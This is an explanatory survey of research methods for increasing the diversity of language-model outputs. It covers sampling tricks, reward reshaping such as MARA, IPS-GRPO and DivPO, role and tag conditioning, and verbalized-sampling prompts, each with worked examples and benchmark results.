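Researchers compare methods by plotting each model as a point, with quality on one axis and diversity on the other. A model is on the quality-diversity frontier if no other model scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other.

A new method has to beat the old model at every temperature, because raising the temperature already trades quality for variety. Suppose the old model scores 85 for quality and 0.30 for diversity at a temperature of 1, and 78 and 0.42 at 1.3. A new method that scores 80 and 0.38 is probably no improvement, even though it adds a lot of variety for a small loss of quality compared with the old model at 1. The old model would probably get about the same scores at a temperature between 1 and 1.3.

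#### More variety from the same distribution

Arithmetic sampling can make a set of replies more varied without changing their average quality. The possible next tokens can be pictured as arcs around a circle, each with a length proportional to its probability. Ordinary sampling picks a separate random point for each reply, while arithmetic sampling picks one random point and spaces the others evenly around the circle. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, so each reply has the same distribution as before, but the points are less likely to land on the same token.

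*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) also reorders the tokens, placing similar ones such as "Christmas" and "christmas" side by side so that evenly spaced points rarely hit both. The test used four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and questions such as what people do before leaving for work. With three answers per question, the models covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of people's common answers than with ordinary sampling. Reordering the tokens accounted for at most 0.33 points of that gain.

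The gains are small, and the method can only spread samples across the variety that the model already has. If one token has a probability of 97%, three evenly spaced points all land on it 91% of the time, about as often as three independent ones. Getting more varied replies from a model that has narrowed this far requires changing its distribution.

### Changing the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues derived the odds between any two replies at the optimum under a KL penalty. Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses that formula in reverse. It chooses rewards that make all good replies equally likely:

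new reward of y = r(y), if r(y) is below τ

new reward of y = r(z) + β × (log ref(z) − log ref(y)), if r(y) is at least τ

Here τ is the threshold for a good reply, and z, the anchor, is the good reply with the highest reference probability in the batch. In the four-reply example, with τ at 0.8 and β at 0.1, only the first two replies count as good. The first is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0. The second has a reference probability of 0.3 against the anchor's 0.4, so its new reward is 1.0 + 0.1 × log(0.4 / 0.3), or 1.029. The bonus exactly offsets its lower reference probability, and both replies end up at just under 50%.

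Sinha and colleagues aim instead to stop common outcomes from gaining ground merely because the model samples them more often. Their method, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group:

new reward = r(outcome) / max(share of the group, ε)

The floor ε keeps very rare outcomes from receiving extremely large rewards. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts reach outcome A, 4 reach B, and every attempt earns a reward of 1. After dividing each reward by its outcome's share of the attempts, each A attempt counts for 1.33 and each B attempt for 4, so both outcomes total 16. In theory, without a KL penalty, training converges to a policy in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

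The two methods and the standard objective aim for very different distributions over the four replies:

| Objective | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Effective number | Average original reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| IPS-GRPO, no penalty | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.86 |

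With MARA, the developer limits the loss of quality by setting the threshold, because any reply above it counts as good enough. IPS-GRPO gives the mediocre third reply a fifth of the probability because its reward is half the highest reward. The probabilities IPS-GRPO aims for also depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 9 to every reward leaves the preferences between replies unchanged, but it would give each of the four replies between 23% and 26% of the probability. Rewards from models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so IPS-GRPO is better suited to automatic checks that score 0 or 1.

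#### MARA on chat, IPS-GRPO on puzzles

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, in the same experiment as the GRPO and RLOO runs described earlier. With a forward KL penalty, MARA produced 4.6 distinct replies out of ten, compared with 3.9 for RLOO. Its score from a second reward model, not used in training, was also higher, at 1.60 compared with 1.28. With the standard penalty, MARA scored 1.45 and produced 4.1 distinct replies, a gain over RLOO that was within the margin of error.

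GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA on their project page as improving diversity "with no loss in quality". The chat test supports the claim about quality, but whether diversity improved depends on the measure. Embedding diversity was 0.19 with or without MARA, compared with 0.22 before training. This may be because MARA equalises the probabilities of exact replies, not of ideas. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, the first idea ends up a hundred times as likely.

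On the 1-or-2 task, where nearly every standard run ended up giving only one number, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. In one drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than a standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but its molecules were not more structurally varied.

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on grids, puzzles and molecules, but not on conversation. On the puzzles, replacing ordinary GRPO with IPS-GRPO raised coverage of the valid causal graphs from 16% to 44%, of the block structures from 32% to 90%, and of the logical formulas from 9.5% to 61%. The causal graph result depends heavily on tuning. With other group sizes and values of ε, coverage fell to as little as 18%.

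The method would be harder to apply to conversation because it has to count how often each outcome occurs. Two long replies are almost never identical, so each would have the same share of the group, and dividing by that share would change nothing. A program would first have to sort the replies by meaning.

### Changing the training pairs or the reward

Standard DPO training often pairs the highest-scoring of several sampled replies with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs a rare good reply with a common poor one. Its method, DivPO, uses a setting ρ to define good and poor. If the scores for a prompt run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, replies above 0.17 are good and replies below 0.13 are poor. DivPO picks the good reply that is least probable under the model or has the rarest words, and the poor reply that is most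 probable or has the most common words. It then trains the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO formula.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to give a random person's first name, birthplace and job. Each model answered 10,000 times. All valid answers earned the same reward, so the program chose both replies in most pairs by rarity alone. The table compares versions of DPO and DivPO that collect new replies during training. A separate reward model supplied the quality score.

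| Model | Unique names, cities and jobs, average share | Answers in the right format | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 24% | 46% | 0.141 |
| After DPO | 9% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| After DivPO | 54% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

DivPO increased variety here with no visible loss of quality, while raising the original model's temperature sharply reduced quality. But the task consisted of a single prompt with three short blanks to fill in.

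On a second task, the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists had 75% more unique words than DPO's and 6% lower reward. They also had more unique words and higher reward than the original Llama's lists. At any given level of quality, DivPO's lists were at least as varied as those from Llama at other temperatures and DPO at other values of β. A harder test would also compare DivPO with DPO at higher temperatures.

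DivPO's advantage shrank when the original Llama model turned the keywords into paragraph-long stories. Stories built on DivPO's keywords had 15% more unique words than those built on DPO's, and a 2% lower reward. They had only 6% more unique words than stories built on the original model's keywords, with nearly the same reward. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test open-ended conversation in these experiments.

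#### Rewards for being different

Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called DARLING that multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. Some invented scores show why multiplying is safer than adding:

| Reply | Quality | Difference from other replies | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good but common | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
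| Good and rare | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the quality and difference scores gives nonsense much less reward than a good common reply, whereas adding them gives it almost as much. Even with multiplication, a model can still increase its reward by giving up quality for novelty, because a reply with a quality of 0.5 and a difference of 0.8 would receive 0.40, more than twice as much as the good common reply.

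### Giving the model something to vary

Two methods from 2026 add a short text before the reply and change that text to vary the replies. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model with numbered roles. The prompt includes an instruction such as "You are role 3", without describing the role, and the model writes one reply in each of six roles. Each reply receives a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five. Five similar replies therefore cannot get a high reward just because the sixth is different.

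Replies earn the diversity reward only if they score above a quality threshold, which the program sets for each prompt from the scores of five replies by the original model. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which are easy ways to make replies look different.

The method, MoDA, raised the embedding diversity of Qwen3-8B to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for a DivPO baseline. The diversity tests included open-ended requests from real users, scientific ideas and creative writing. Because the reward measured something close to embedding distance, a simple count is more convincing evidence of variety. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave about 18 different shades and the trained one gave 40. The trained model's average accuracy on seven tests of general ability was 10.3 points higher than the original model's and 7 points higher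 than the DivPO model's.

A user or program has to supply the role numbers to get this variety. Without them, the model is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant, which suits questions with one right answer but leaves little variety in its default replies.

#### Annotations from the start of training

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own tags for features such as topic, location and action before each reply. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch on documents with a few such tags before each passage. During SFT, each example reply also had tags in front of it, but the researchers excluded these tags from the loss. The models therefore learned to write a reply for given tags, while their choice of tags stayed close to what they had learned from the much broader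 original documents.

The finished model first writes tags, then a reply that fits them. When asked for a story that begins "Once upon a time", an ordinary SFT model wrote about a young girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. The tagged model chose Baghdad as the location and wrote about a woman drawn to a shadow.

Springer and colleagues had a language model label eight features of each story, including genre, setting and the main character's name, and averaged their entropies. At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, the SFT model 6.88 and the tagged model 8.30, so tagging closed about 85% of the gap between the SFT and base models. The tagged and SFT models had almost the same average accuracy on nine standard tests, at 62.3% and 62.4%. The tagged models' replies were also more varied on three sets of open-ended chat prompts.

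The tags also worked better than raising the temperature. Across temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1, the tagged models' stories were much more varied than the SFT models' at similar judged quality. Raising the temperature of the SFT models lowered quality and eventually stopped adding variety.

The method cannot easily fix an existing model, because most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers added tags only during SFT. At 1 billion parameters, that version scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. The experiments also stopped at SFT, so they do not show whether the variety would last through PPO or other reward training. A reward could favour certain tags and narrow the model's choice of them.

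### Prescribing a mix of viewpoints

On contested questions, a developer might want a particular mix of views rather than equal shares. Dierking and colleagues consider matching a prescribed mix instead of rewarding whichever side annotators prefer. Ordinary reward training does not match the mix because it exaggerates the majority's share.

The formula for the optimum shows what a matching reward would have to do. If the reference model chooses a side with probability q and the developer wants probability s, that side needs an extra reward of

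β × (log(s / (1 − s)) − log(q / (1 − q)))

Suppose the reference model recommends planning a trip in detail 90% of the time, the desired share is 60%, and β is 0.1. The formula gives −0.18, so advice to leave the itinerary open must get a reward 0.18 higher than advice to plan. MARA makes a similar correction, with equal shares as the goal.

If both answers are reasonable, the change doesn't have to lower quality. Choosing the shares is the harder problem, because surveys of different countries would give different numbers. A matched model can also give each user only one view, even if its answers are balanced across thousands of users. Lake and colleagues prefer a single reply that covers several views, but that would need a different reward.

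### Asking for several replies at once

Users who cannot retrain a model can change the temperature or the prompt. Temperature has limited effect once a few tokens hold most of the probability. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that replies stayed similar even at high temperatures, and that chat template markers, which show whose turn it is, reduced variety further.

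Verbalized sampling changes the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes with the probability of each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a model whose replies vary little still gives its most typical response to this prompt, but that this response is now a varied set. The user can also ask for only replies with probabilities below a limit, such as 10%, and lower limits produced more variety.

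In their most informative test, they measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's output on a poem-writing task at successive stages of training. The base model's embedding diversity was 45%. With an ordinary request for one poem, diversity fell to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at every stage. After DPO, the model therefore retained 24% of the base model's diversity with the ordinary prompt and 67% with verbalized sampling.

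People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of texts from commercial and open models on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One reply per request | Several replies | Several replies with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once, while most of the gain for poems and stories came from asking for probabilities.

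The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, according to an automatic judge, though less so in larger models. Versions that reasoned first or spread the requests over several turns improved quality in larger models. The team also compared the methods at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verbalized sampling gave a better balance of quality and diversity than the other two prompts, so it did more than trade quality for diversity.

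#### Simulated conversations

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling in conversations where one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. A model played the person being persuaded. At each turn it proposed several replies, and the program drew one of them. The donations were closer to those of real participants than they were with ordinary prompting. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling did about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on the real conversations, though the simulated people still used more complex language than real ones. This tests whether a model can imitate varied people, which is different from giving varied help as an assistant.

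#### Whether the probabilities help

The probabilities a model states need not match its token probabilities, but they can still be informative. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states and averaged its stated probabilities over ten attempts, the averages were close to how often the states' names appear in a large collection of web text.

Another comparison found little benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model could list. After up to 50 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had covered 88.6% with a plain request for all answers and 89.8% with a request that included probabilities. For GPT-4o, the figures were 89.8% and 84.3%. A plain request may be enough when the answers are short and easy to list. The human ratings suggest that the probabilities matter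 more for longer creative text.

### Whether the loss can be repaired after training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 study that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing only how people use the finished model. Their evidence is that, on nearly all tasks, the Think models' answers were no more varied with reasoning switched off.

The two exceptions were small. The change restored about a sixth of the embedding diversity that the Think model had lost relative to the base model on IFEval, and about a seventh on stories. On school mathematics, embedding diversity did not change, but the contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the rise to a wider range of wrong answers, which is not useful variety.

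The experiment is weak evidence about other changes at inference, because the researchers still asked for one answer at a time. The verbalized sampling results contradict the wider conclusion, at least for poems. A change of prompt nearly tripled the diversity of poems from a Tulu 3 model after DPO, so the model could still write many poems that it rarely produced by default. The two studies used different models and tasks. Olmo 3 had 7 billion parameters and Tulu 3 had 70 billion, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found larger gains in more capable models. Neither group tried verbalized sampling on Olmo 3.

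Both sets of results fit a weaker version of the conclusion, that prompting recovered only part of the lost variety. Verbalized sampling recovered two thirds of the base model's diversity. Springer and colleagues also asked instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for several different stories in one reply. The stories became more varied, but still less so than the base models' stories.

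Prompting also leaves the model's default behavior unchanged. When a model writes five poems in one reply, it can make the fifth different because the first four are already in its context. But a thousand people who each ask for a single poem with an ordinary prompt will still get much the same poem.
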